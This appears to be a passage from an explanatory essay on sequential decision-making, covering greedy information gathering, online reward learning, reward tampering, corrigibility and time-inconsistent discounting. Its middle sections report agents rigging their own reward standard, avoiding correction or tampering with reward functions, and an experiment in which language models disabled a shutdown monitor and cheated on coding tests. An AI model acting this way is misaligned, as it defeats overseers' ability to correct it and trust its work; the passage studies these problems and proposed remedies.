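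The main example is an agent that places sensors one at a time to cover an area, and sees whether each one works before placing the next. If a sensor works, a neighbouring one adds less than it would have at the start, because the two overlap. If it fails, the neighbour adds the same amount as it would have at the start. This assumes that sensors fail independently. If one success made others more likely, a later sensor's expected contribution could rise and the condition could be violated.

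Golovin and Krause prove that if the condition holds and no item is ever expected to reduce the total, greedy choice obtains at least $1 - 1/e$ of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of picks. This is the same share as when nothing is learned. If the greedy agent has $\ell$ picks and the best policy has $k$, the share is at least $1 - e^{-\ell/k}$, so a greedy agent with twice as many picks gets at least 86%.

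Mutual information does not satisfy the condition in general. Looking at the second coin gives 0 bits before the agent has seen the first coin and 1 bit afterwards. But when tests are free of noise and the agent wants to identify one hypothesis among many, the total probability of the hypotheses it has ruled out is adaptive submodular. Picking the most informative test is then the same as picking the one that rules out the most probability. This strategy needs, on average, at most on the order of $\ln(1/p_{\min})$ times as many tests as the best possible strategy, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis.

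The agent also has to seek information about the right question. Suppose a patient has one of 100 equally likely diseases, each with its own test, and a doctor needs to know only whether it is measles. The measles test settles this. A doctor who wants to learn as much as possible about which disease the patient has would have no reason to prefer that test to the others, and may run about 50 tests before finding out whether it is measles.

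Even with the right question, greedy choice can waste many steps. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, construct a family of problems that show this. One of them amounts to questioning a machine that holds a secret number from 0 to 1,023 and will report any of its ten binary digits. A hidden switch, equally likely to be on or off, determines whether the machine reports every digit correctly or every digit flipped. The agent can ask for a digit, ask for the switch's position, or ask whether the secret is a particular number.

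Eleven questions are enough: one for the switch and ten for the digits. But the switch alone reveals nothing about the number, and neither does a digit that is as likely to be flipped as not. Asking "Is it 137?" has an expected gain of about 0.011 bits, so the greedy agent prefers it. The same is true after each "no", so the agent tries the numbers one at a time and needs about 512 questions on average. As the number of hypotheses $n$ grows, the ratio of the questions it needs to those the best policy needs grows in proportion to $n/\log n$.

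Golovin and colleagues keep the greedy rule but change the step reward. They pair up all the hypotheses that would give different answers to the agent's question, and weight each pair by the product of its two probabilities. A test breaks a pair if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses, and the agent picks the test that it expects to break the most total weight. In the example, asking for the switch or for any digit breaks three quarters of the pairs, while "Is it 137?" usually breaks about 0.2%. The greedy agent now finishes in eleven questions.

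This works because the weight of broken pairs is adaptive submodular. Golovin and colleagues bound the new rule's cost at $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times the lowest possible cost. *Adaptive Submodularity* now states the general theorem behind this bound with a squared logarithm, so the true guarantee may be weaker, but even the weaker guarantee is far better than $n/\log n$ for large problems.

Examples as bad as the secret number may be rare in practice. Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, study problems in which some available test always has a chance of a "yes" within $\delta$ of one half. If the tests are free of noise, greedy choice needs at most

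$$\frac{H(Y)}{h(\tfrac{1}{2} + \delta)}$$

tests on average, where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the answer and $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability $p$ of a "yes". No policy can average fewer than $H(Y)$. In two collections of animal images, $\delta$ was 0.22 and 0.17, which puts greedy choice within about 17% and 9% of that minimum. Even at $\delta = 0.4$, it needs only about twice the minimum.

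Noise weakens these guarantees, especially if repeating a test repeats its error. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) shows that greedy choice still gathers nearly as much information as possible in this setting if different answers to the question produce sufficiently different test results. If the results are too similar, greedy choice fails to pick informative tests. The machine with the switch is an extreme case of this, since every digit is equally likely to read 0 or 1 whatever the secret number is.

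### Does more knowledge bring more reward?

In the wells example, a small bonus for information lets the stepwise agent do as well as the planner. Suppose the agent adds 2 to a step's expected reward for each bit it expects to gain. The first draw from B then scores 5 + 2 = 7 against A's 6, so the agent tries B. After that it has nothing left to learn, so it uses the better well and averages 21.

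Suppose we add a well C, which gives no water but has an inscription that settles an irrelevant question with 16 equally likely answers. Reading it provides 4 bits, so C scores 8. The agent goes to C first, then to B, then to the better of A and B, for an average total of 0 + 5 + 8 = 13. It would have got 18 by ignoring information. A bonus of 1.2 per bit would avoid this, but the right rate depends on what the information is for and how many steps remain. Learning about B is worth 4 before the last two draws and nothing after them.

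If C instead displayed a new random number at every visit, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors would keep going back. Rewarding information gain avoids this problem, because the agent learns nothing lasting about the well from the numbers. Caron and colleagues prove that information bonuses shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain how its environment works, so they eventually stop distorting the original task.

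Information bonuses can also shrink too soon. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) examines *active inference*, a theory of behaviour used in neuroscience in which an agent adds expected information to expected reward at a fixed exchange rate. The paper compares it with methods whose bonus reflects how far the agent may have underestimated an action's value. After $N$ tries, that error is typically of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the information gain from another try is only of order $1/N$.

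For example, suppose a drug cures about half of all patients. After 100 patients, a doctor's estimate of the cure rate is typically off by about 0.05, and the next patient provides about 0.007 bits of information. After 10,000 patients, the estimate is typically off by about 0.005, and the next patient provides about 0.00007 bits. The error has fallen by a factor of 10 and the information by a factor of 100, so a bonus that is a fixed multiple of the information eventually becomes smaller than the possible error.

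If the best action has a run of bad luck and the bonus is too small to make up for it, the agent can give up on that action, like the doctor who abandons a better drug after early failures. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that for any fixed exchange rate, there is a problem with four states and two actions in which such a greedy agent has at least a 1 in 24 chance of almost never taking the best action again. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The usual form of active inference picks actions partly at random, and its regret grows at the same rate because it never stops choosing worse actions.

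Taking the square root of the information gain solves the first problem. Kandemir and Çelikok multiply the square root by the range of possible future values and a slowly growing factor, and prove that regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Raising the information gain to a higher power can prevent the agent from taking the best action, and a lower power makes it explore for too long.

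Even the corrected bonus has no advantage if the reward stays the same throughout. Its guarantee is weaker than that of a method based only on errors that affect the current reward, because the bonus also encourages the agent to learn about consequences that make no difference to the reward. The bound is higher by a factor of up to the square root of the number of states an action can lead to, so with nine such states it is up to three times as high. An agent that must also learn how to interpret its observations can do worse still. Kandemir and Çelikok describe one that prefers an inferior action because it produces many distinct observations, much like the agent drawn to well C.

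Rewarding information helps when the goal may change in response to what the agent has learned. Suppose an agent's records, by chance, understate how often an action leads to a certain place, and the next goal rewards being there. A bonus designed for one fixed goal may not cover that error, and Kandemir and Çelikok show that an adversary who chooses goals this way can make the method's regret grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The square-root information bonus covers errors about all of an action's consequences at once, so regret still grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. An older technique, which puts a margin of error around the whole set of transition probabilities, gives similar protection. The same reasoning applies without an adversary if the agent sets its own goals from the data it has collected.

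## What if learning changes what the agent counts as reward?

In the examples so far, the agent may not have known how much water a well would give, but it knew that water counted as reward. Some agents also have to learn what counts. A new employee may not know whether the boss cares more about speed or accuracy, and engineers often train AI systems to infer a reward function from human feedback because they can't write one down. If such an agent acts while it is still learning, it may finish with a different standard from the one it used for its early steps. The proof that re-scoring changes nothing on average assumed one reward function throughout, so it doesn't cover this case.

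### A robot with two possible jobs

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explores the problem using the example of a household robot that doesn't know whether its job is cooking or washing. It starts in a central square. One step north is a room with two uncooked pizzas, and one step south is a room with a patch of mud. The robot cooks the pizzas or washes the mud just by entering the room. One step west is a lever that sets its job to washing, and two steps east is a lever that sets it to cooking.

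Each pizza is worth 0.5 and the mud nothing under the cooking standard, while the mud is worth 0.5 and the pizzas nothing under the washing standard. Under both standards, every move reduces the reward by 0.05 except the last, when the robot ends the episode by walking into a wall. The robot gives each standard a probability of 1/2 until it pulls a lever. After that, it gives a probability of 1 to the standard corresponding to the lever it pulled last.

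Armstrong compares four ways of scoring the robot's plans.

The **retrospective total** is the reward for the whole history, measured by the final standard. The best route by this measure is to cook the pizzas, go to the cooking lever and stop, which brings 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The trip to the lever produces nothing and only makes the pizzas the robot has already cooked count in full instead of half.

Suppose the robot counts **only future rewards, by the final standard**. Its plan can then change midway. At the start there is no past, so it makes the same plan, worth 0.8. But once it has cooked the pizzas and returned to the centre, they no longer count, and it has no reason to visit the cooking lever. It now prefers to wash the mud and pull the washing lever, in either order, for a further 0.35. If it washes first, the mud no longer counts either, so it skips the lever and stops. It has done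 both jobs by a half-and-half standard, for a total of 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.6. If it pulls the washing lever first, the pizzas end up worth nothing and the total is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A robot that foresees this can wash the mud at once, so that it will never prefer to switch to washing. Next it pulls the cooking lever, and only then cooks, for a total of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

**The robot can judge everything by its current standard.** It starts with even odds, so it does both jobs without touching a lever and gets 0.6. Under this rule, the robot can also abandon its own plans. Suppose the cooking lever is in the pizza room and the washing lever is beside the mud. The robot sets out to do both jobs, but entering the pizza room changes its standard to cooking, and it stops there. It finishes with 0.45 by its original standard and 0.95 by its new one.

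**Each step by the standard held at that step.** This is the running total. It never leads the robot to abandon a plan, because it attaches a fixed reward to each step given the history so far. But the best route is to pull the cooking lever, cook, pull the washing lever and then wash. The robot collects 1.5, less 0.45 for nine moves, for a total of 1.05. (Washing first and cooking second brings the same amount.)

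| Scoring rule | What the robot does | Expected at the start | By the final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history, final standard | Cook, cooking lever | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Future only, re-planning | Cook, wash | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Future only, re-planning | Cook, washing lever, wash | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Future only, planning around its later self | Wash, cooking lever, cook | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Current standard | Cook, wash | 0.6 | 0.6 |
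| Each step by its own standard | Cooking lever, cook, washing lever, wash | 1.05 | 0.05 |

A stepwise maximiser in this house cooks the pizzas for an expected reward of 0.45 and stops, since any further move would lower its reward by 0.05. Judged by its final standard, it gets 0.35 less than the planner, which gets 0.8. But the stepwise maximiser does better if both are judged by the same job, with 0.95 against the planner's 0.8 if the job is cooking, and −0.05 against −0.2 if it is washing. The planner gets more by its own final standard only because it chose that standard.

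### When can an agent steer what it learns?

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that separate learning a standard from choosing one. They describe a learning process by the probability $P(R \mid h)$ that it gives to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. Averaging the reward functions by these probabilities gives the agent's average standard:

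$$\bar R_h = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

The process is *unriggable* if the agent can't push this average in any direction. From any point $h_t$ that the agent might reach, the expected final standard

$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_t, \pi)\, \bar R_h$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is learning about something that its actions don't affect. Let $\mu$ be an environment, meaning a full description of how the world would respond to anything the agent did. There must be probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$, which don't depend on the agent's policy, such that

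$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

In an uninfluenceable process, the agent's history can affect what it counts as reward only by providing evidence about which environment it is in. Every such process is unriggable, because whatever the agent does, its future beliefs about the environment will on average equal its present ones.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. The banker standard is easier to satisfy, so it gives a reward of 10 and the doctor standard gives 1. Whether the child is really learning depends on what the parents might say:

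- If the parents always agree, and are equally likely to favour either career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent independently favours either career with equal chances, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. But the child can influence it. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". For her answer to settle the matter, banking must be right in this environment, and for his answer to settle it, medicine must be.
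- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

In an unriggable process, the average standard is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. This restores the agreement between the running and retrospective totals. Let $\bar R_t$ be the average standard after step $t$, and $\bar R_{\text{end}}$ the final one. The reward that a given standard assigns to step $t$ depends only on the history up to then, $h_t$, so

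$$E\big[\bar R_{\text{end}}(h_t) \,\big|\, h_t\big] = \bar R_t(h_t)$$

Averaging over histories and adding up the steps makes the two expected totals equal for every policy.

Suppose we remove both levers from the robot's house and put the owner two steps to the east. The owner is equally likely to want cooking or washing, and tells the robot which when it arrives. Cooking and then visiting the owner now brings 0.8 or −0.2, an average of 0.3. Scoring each step by the standard held at the time also gives 0.3. The best plan is to do both jobs without asking, which averages 0.6. The robot no longer gains anything by going east after cooking.

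### Why even odds are not enough

An agent can exploit an unriggable process. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Either way, there is an even chance that the reward will be for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

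Armstrong had already described this weakness in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), using an agent that doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can produce three units of one outcome or one unit of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. If it never asks which is right, it produces three units of the easier outcome, for an expected value of 1.5. Now suppose it knows that a reliable source, if asked, would say the harder outcome is right. After asking, it would produce only one unit, for a value of 1, so it prefers not to ask.

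Asking leaves the overall probability that cake is right at 1/2, but lowers the probability that cake is right given that cake is easy from 1/2 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires that, for any fact $F$ and any action, the expected later probability of a standard given $F$ must equal its present probability given $F$. The version without $F$ is called "conservation of expected ethics". It resembles the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, roughly that someone who knows what they will believe later should believe it now. The stronger requirement, with $F$, amounts to uninfluenceability if $F$ is a complete description of the environment.

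Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same probabilities of observations and the same average standard after every history. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates this by adding a ghost to the case where the parents answer independently. The ghost has already decided on the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. Every history is as probable as before, but the parent's answer now reveals a decision made before the child asked.

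The theorem offers limited reassurance because it also covers the chess agent, so some uninfluenceable process would make that agent deliberately lose in the same way. Matching the averages doesn't guarantee that the agent learns a fact its designers care about.

The ghost also helps show why a process that is unriggable but influenceable is fragile. Suppose the child reads the mother's diary and now thinks she has an 80% chance of saying "banker". The father's chance of saying it is still 50%, so the child can make "banker" more or less likely by choosing whom to ask. If both parents' answers came from the ghost, reading its diary would change the odds equally for both, and the process would stay unriggable.

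### Accepting less under every standard

A riggable process can lead an agent to give up reward by every standard it is considering. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces reward by 1. The child asks her because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. Yet asking him would have been worth 10 instead of 9 by the banker standard, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor standard. Like the agent that buys a permit for well B and never uses it, the child gives up 1 and gains nothing. The robot does the same when it walks to the cooking lever after cooking.

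An agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice under its best policy. Its actions cannot change its expected final standard, so a policy that is certain to do worse by every candidate standard also has a lower expected value.

For riggable processes, Armstrong and colleagues prove that the danger is always close. If a process is riggable, someone can replace its reward functions with others, leaving the rest of the process alone, so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Riggability means that at some point two actions, $a$ and $b$, lead to different expected standards. Call them $R_a$ and $R_b$, and assign these rewards:

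| | Reward after action $a$ | Reward after action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| By standard $R_a$ | 1 | 2 |
| By standard $R_b$ | −1 | 0 |

Both standards rank $b$ above $a$ by 1. But an agent that takes $a$ ends up with $R_a$ and scores 1, while one that takes $b$ ends up with $R_b$ and scores 0, so the agent takes $a$. The learning process itself does nothing to prevent this, though a riggable agent with other reward functions may not behave so badly.

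### Asking what the answer would have been

To remedy this, Armstrong and colleagues base the standard on a counterfactual. If someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function a note in an envelope will specify in an hour, the agent can write the note itself. But if the instruction refers to what the note would have specified had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by rewriting it.

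In general, the designer picks a fixed default policy $\pi_0$ and uses the standard that the original process would have produced under it:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy but not on the agent's actions, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

They tested this on a small grid where the money is one step north of the start, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Collecting the money earns 10 by the banker standard, collecting the stethoscope earns 1 by the doctor standard, and each move costs 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked anyone gives each standard a probability of 1/2. The default policy is to go straight to the mother, so the researchers treated her answer as correct. They trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning. The best policies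 were worth:

| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, with even odds | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, with even odds | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it walks over to her because the standard changes only when the agent hears her answer. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them and takes the money, which still counts for half. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, and it follows the wrong standard whenever the parents disagree.

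The remedy has practical drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while the agent is running will be riggable, so designers would have to settle a lot in advance. The agent also has to predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following.

### Agents that foresee a change of standard

Another approach lets the reward function change but has the agent plan by its current one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the result depends on whether the agent takes the coming change into account. In their example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes a certain person, that person corrects the function. The agent can also change the function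 by stepping on certain tiles.

An ordinary reward maximiser counts each reward by the reward function in force when it arrives. It uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds valuable and then collects both, much like the robot that flips its own standard. An agent that plans by its current function and foresees the effect of a correction avoids both the person and the tiles, and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its current function would never change has no reason to avoid the person or use the tiles, so it lets the person correct it and gathers diamonds, as its designers intended.

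Economists call an agent *sophisticated* if it predicts its own later choices and plans around them, and *naive* if it wrongly expects to follow its present plan. In the example of the robot's house, sophistication raised the total reward from 0.6 or 0.25 to 0.65. Here it preserves a mistake, because the agent uses its foresight to meet the standard it has now. Whether that foresight helps anyone else depends on whether the standard is right.

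Naivety is also risky. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) draws a similar distinction and finds that agents that ignore the possibility of self-modification are indifferent to it, so they may damage themselves. The result about ignoring corrections also depends on assumptions. For example, if others can read an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

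Everitt and colleagues point out that an uninfluenceable learner can instead plan for corrections, and would go to the person early to find out what to collect. But it may ignore a genuine correction if its model of the person is wrong, or seek information by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the person. They suggest a combination in which the agent learns its standard this way but ignores possible changes to the learning process, so that people can still replace that process.

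*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses a stepwise maximiser to build an agent that accepts changes to its goal. Suppose an agent is heading for a target, and a tile on the way may trigger a request to shut down. By the agent's original goal, going straight to the target and refusing any request is worth 10, detouring to press a button that blocks requests is worth 9, and going straight to the target but accepting requests is worth 6. If its designers only forbid refusal, the agent will press the button. Hudson's method gives each action the value it would have had if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight to the target and accepting scores 10.1, while pressing the button and accepting scores 9.1.

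The agent maximises only this immediate score, so it has no later reward to protect by resisting a change. As with other step rewards that include future value, someone still has to estimate the values. Hudson proves that the method does not reduce performance before a request arrives, provided that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival and that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions.

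In one experiment, three language models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their goal was just to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time. They still cheated in about 92% of cases with the transformed goal, so it made them accept shutdown but didn't make them more honest about the task.

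An agent can also use its current standard to decide which experiences to learn from. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a system that does this whenever a reward differs noticeably from what it predicted. The system simulates two short periods of training, one with the new experience and one without, and scores the resulting policies by its current estimates. It keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score. If those estimates are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the system rejects every experience that would lower the true total by more than $2\varepsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$.

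On four gridworlds and three simulated control tasks, the system performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited flaws in the reward they observed. The system needs some initial experience free of such exploits to learn what the task is. If it learns the wrong standard from that experience, $\varepsilon$ is large and the guarantee is weak, and the system could then reject the experiences that would correct it.

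### What makes a standard learned

The agent has learned its final standard only if the right standard depends on facts that the agent's actions can't change, and the agent updates its beliefs about those facts by conditioning. When both conditions hold, the running and retrospective totals agree on average, and a stepwise maximiser that falls short has neglected later steps or useful information, as in the earlier examples. If either condition fails, a higher retrospective total may only mean that the agent ended up with an easier standard.

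An uninfluenceable standard can still be a bad one. A robot that learns what its owner wants and does the opposite meets the definition, and so does one with a permanent goal of making its owner smile, which might drug the owner to achieve it. (Whether the final standard deserves any authority over earlier steps is a separate question.)

Human feedback rarely meets the conditions in full, because what people say depends on what the agent does and when it asks. If the new employee's boss decided long ago that accuracy matters more than speed, the answer will be the same whenever the employee asks. But if the boss decides only when asked, an employee who prefers fast work can wait until a deadline is close, when the boss is more likely to choose speed. People may also still be finding out what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer that tries to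 infer a reward function from the actions of someone who is still learning to act on it and so makes mistakes.

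## What if the agent's preferences shift as time passes?

The robot and the child in the last section changed their standards because of something they did or heard. An agent's preferences can also change just because time passes, even if it learns nothing. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise at the next step for a reward of −16, and receive a reward of 30 at the step after that. The person divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person doesn't exercise. The person ends up with a total reward of −1, despite knowing every number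 from the start.

### Why exponential discounting is special

An agent *discounts* the future if it gives a reward less weight the longer it has to wait. Let $d(k)$ be the weight of a reward that is $k$ steps away. At step $\tau$, the agent values a plan at

$$\sum_{t \ge \tau} d(t-\tau)\, r_t$$

Under *exponential* discounting, the kind that the Gittins index assumes, $d(k) = \delta^k$. The gym member uses *hyperbolic* discounting, with $d(k) = 1/(1+k)$. The first day of delay halves a reward's weight, but the thirty-first lowers it by only about 3%. Such an agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. Thirty days later, it prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because it values the $110 at only $55. Many people make the same pair of choices.

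An agent is *time-inconsistent* if its preferences reverse because time passes, not because it learns something new. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if an agent uses the same discount function $d$ at every date, only exponential discounting prevents such reversals. A reward $k+1$ steps away has $d(k+1)/d(k)$ times the weight of one $k$ steps away. After one step has passed, this ratio becomes $d(k)/d(k-1)$. The two ratios are equal for every $k$ only when discounting is exponential. Otherwise, they differ for some $k$, and an agent choosing between a later reward of 1 and an earlier reward whose value lies between the two ratios will prefer one before the step and the other afterwards.

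Strotz's result concerns weights that depend on how far away a reward is. Weights can also depend on the calendar. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason does not get stronger or weaker as the day approaches. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a classification that covers both kinds of weight. They let the agent use a new list of weights at every step, where $d^k_t$ is the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. The agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

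$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

The agent has to keep its original weights for the remaining dates, although it can multiply them all by the same positive number. An agent that counts every reward equally up to a fixed date and ignores everything after it meets this condition. So does one that gives a reward at step $t$ a weight of $1/t^2$, which makes it more patient as it gets older. The fuller version of the paper, *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), notes that growing patience can help in bandit problems, where an exponential discounter may stop testing a good option too soon.

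An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead fails the test, and Lattimore and Hutter show how badly it can do. Suppose an agent can take a prize once, and the prize is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about later steps. At the first step, it compares 1/2 with 2/3 and waits. At the second, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It keeps waiting forever and gets 0. A stepwise maximiser would have taken the 1/2 at once, and an exponential discounter with $\delta = 0.9$ would have planned from the start to take the 3/4 at the third step, and then done so.

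### A task with four possible dates

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) uses a simpler kind of bias. Someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better every week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The report brings the same benefit whenever the person writes it. An agent that gives every week the same weight writes it in week 1 and misses the film worth 3.

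A *present-biased* agent gives full weight to the current week and, in this example, half weight to every later week. As with the robot in the last section, its choice depends on whether it is naive or sophisticated. The naive agent compares writing the report now with writing it on the best later date, while the sophisticated agent compares writing it now with writing it on the date it would actually choose if it waited. It finds that date by working backwards from week 4, using the preferences it will have in each week.

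| Week | Cost now | Naive agent expects, if it waits | Sophisticated agent expects, if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Week 2, counted as 2.5: waits | Week 2, counted as 2.5: waits |
| 2 | 5 | Week 3, counted as 4: waits | Week 4, counted as 6.5: writes |
| 3 | 8 | Week 4, counted as 6.5: waits | Week 4, counted as 6.5: would wait |
| 4 | 13 | Has to write | Would have to write |

The naive agent postpones the report three times and loses 13 units of reward. The sophisticated agent knows that in week 3 it would put the report off until week 4, so it writes it in week 2 and loses 5. It would have lost only 3 by writing the report in week 1, but foresight does not remove its bias, and in week 1 it prefers losing 5 next week to losing 3 now.

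Even a small bias can greatly reduce a naive agent's total reward. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) retells a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept putting off sending a package. Suppose the effort of sending it reduces the sender's total reward by 30, each day of delay reduces it by 1, and the sender overestimates today's effort by 5%. Sending the package today then seems to reduce the total by 31.5, while sending it tomorrow seems to reduce it by only 31. The same comparison leads the sender to wait every day until the deadline, and if that is day 100, the delay reduces the total by 99. A sophisticated sender would accept one day's delay but not two, so it would send the package on day 1 or day 2.

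Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent whose discounting is nearly consistent loses little, as judged by its initial preferences. Their bound on the loss adds up the differences between the discount weights the agent uses at consecutive steps. This sum stays small if the differences are only rounding errors, but a constant bias like the package sender's adds to it every day.

### Foresight and commitment

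Strotz described three ways an agent can respond to its own inconsistency. It can fail to notice and keep re-planning, like the naive agent, whom Strotz called a "spendthrift". It can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, like the sophisticated agent. Or it can commit itself, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz, for instance, took an academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, and gave up some interest to do so.

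Sophisticated agents can also give up some reward to avoid temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe two people walking to a vegetarian café. The naive one takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and stops there. The sophisticated one takes a longer route and reaches the café.

How much a commitment helps depends on when it starts. In week 1, the person with the report counts the four costs as 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5. If they could commit then, they would choose week 2, at a cost of 5, the same as with sophisticated planning. Before week 1, all four costs are in the future and count half, so the person would commit to week 1, at a cost of 3. Strotz drew a similar conclusion and would have let people commit their future spending as long as the commitment began a couple of years later. A naive agent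 would never pay for a commitment, because it expects to carry out its plan anyway.

Foresight can do harm when the steps bring rewards instead of costs. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's second example, the same person has a free ticket for one of the four films, now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The naive agent waits in weeks 1 and 2, because 3 and 5 are both less than 6.5, half of 13. In week 3 it uses the ticket and gets 8, which is more than 6.5. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would use the ticket in week 3 if it waited until then. It would therefore use the ticket in week 2, because 5 is more than half of 8. Knowing this, it goes to the worst film in week 1, because 3 is more than half of 5.

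Repeated naive reasoning leads to the sophisticated agent's choice. A naive agent with a four-week ticket stops in week 3. It would stop in week 2 if the ticket ran out after week 3, and in week 1 if the ticket ran out after week 2. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) uses rounds of naive reasoning to find the sophisticated solution for a class of continuous-time problems. If the agent could commit in week 1, it would compare 3 with 6.5, bind itself to week 4, and get the full 13 instead of stopping early.

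The same contrast between costs and rewards holds much more widely. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies tasks in which the agent chooses a path through a network of possible steps. Suppose the present counts $b$ times as much as the future ($b$ is 2 in the examples above). When the steps have costs, a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most $b$ times the lowest possible, while a naive agent's can exceed the lowest by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network. When the steps have rewards, a naive agent always gets at least $1/b$ of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may get a share that shrinks exponentially as the network grows. Removing a small fraction of the steps in advance can greatly improve the sophisticated agent's worst result.

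An agent that knows only partly how biased it is can still incur large costs. Kleinberg and colleagues show that an agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a naive one. An agent that overestimates its bias as $b'$ incurs at most $b'$ times the lowest possible cost.

### Consistent and still short-sighted

A stepwise maximiser is an exponential discounter with $\delta = 0$. It is indifferent between any two future options, and starts to prefer one only when that option becomes available now. It therefore never strictly reverses a preference, and in this sense it is time-consistent. Skalse and Abate include $\delta = 0$ in their list of consistent cases. (Lattimore and Hutter's definition is stricter and excludes it, because indifference turns into preference.)

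This agent gets the worst possible result in both of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples. Each week it compares what it would lose now by writing the report with losing nothing now, so it waits until it has no choice and loses 13. With the film ticket, it compares 3 now with nothing now and takes the 3.

A less extreme agent can do equally badly. Suppose an exponential discounter halves the weight of a cost or reward for every week of delay. In week 1, it values the costs of 3, 5, 8 and 13 at 3, 2.5, 2 and about 1.6. It therefore plans to write the report in week 4, never changes its mind, and incurs the cost of 13. The same weights lead it to use the film ticket in week 1.

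| Agent | Cost of the report | Value of the film | Departs from its plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all weeks equal weight | 3 | 13 | No |
| Present-biased and naive | 13 | 8 | Yes |
| Present-biased and sophisticated | 5 | 3 | No |
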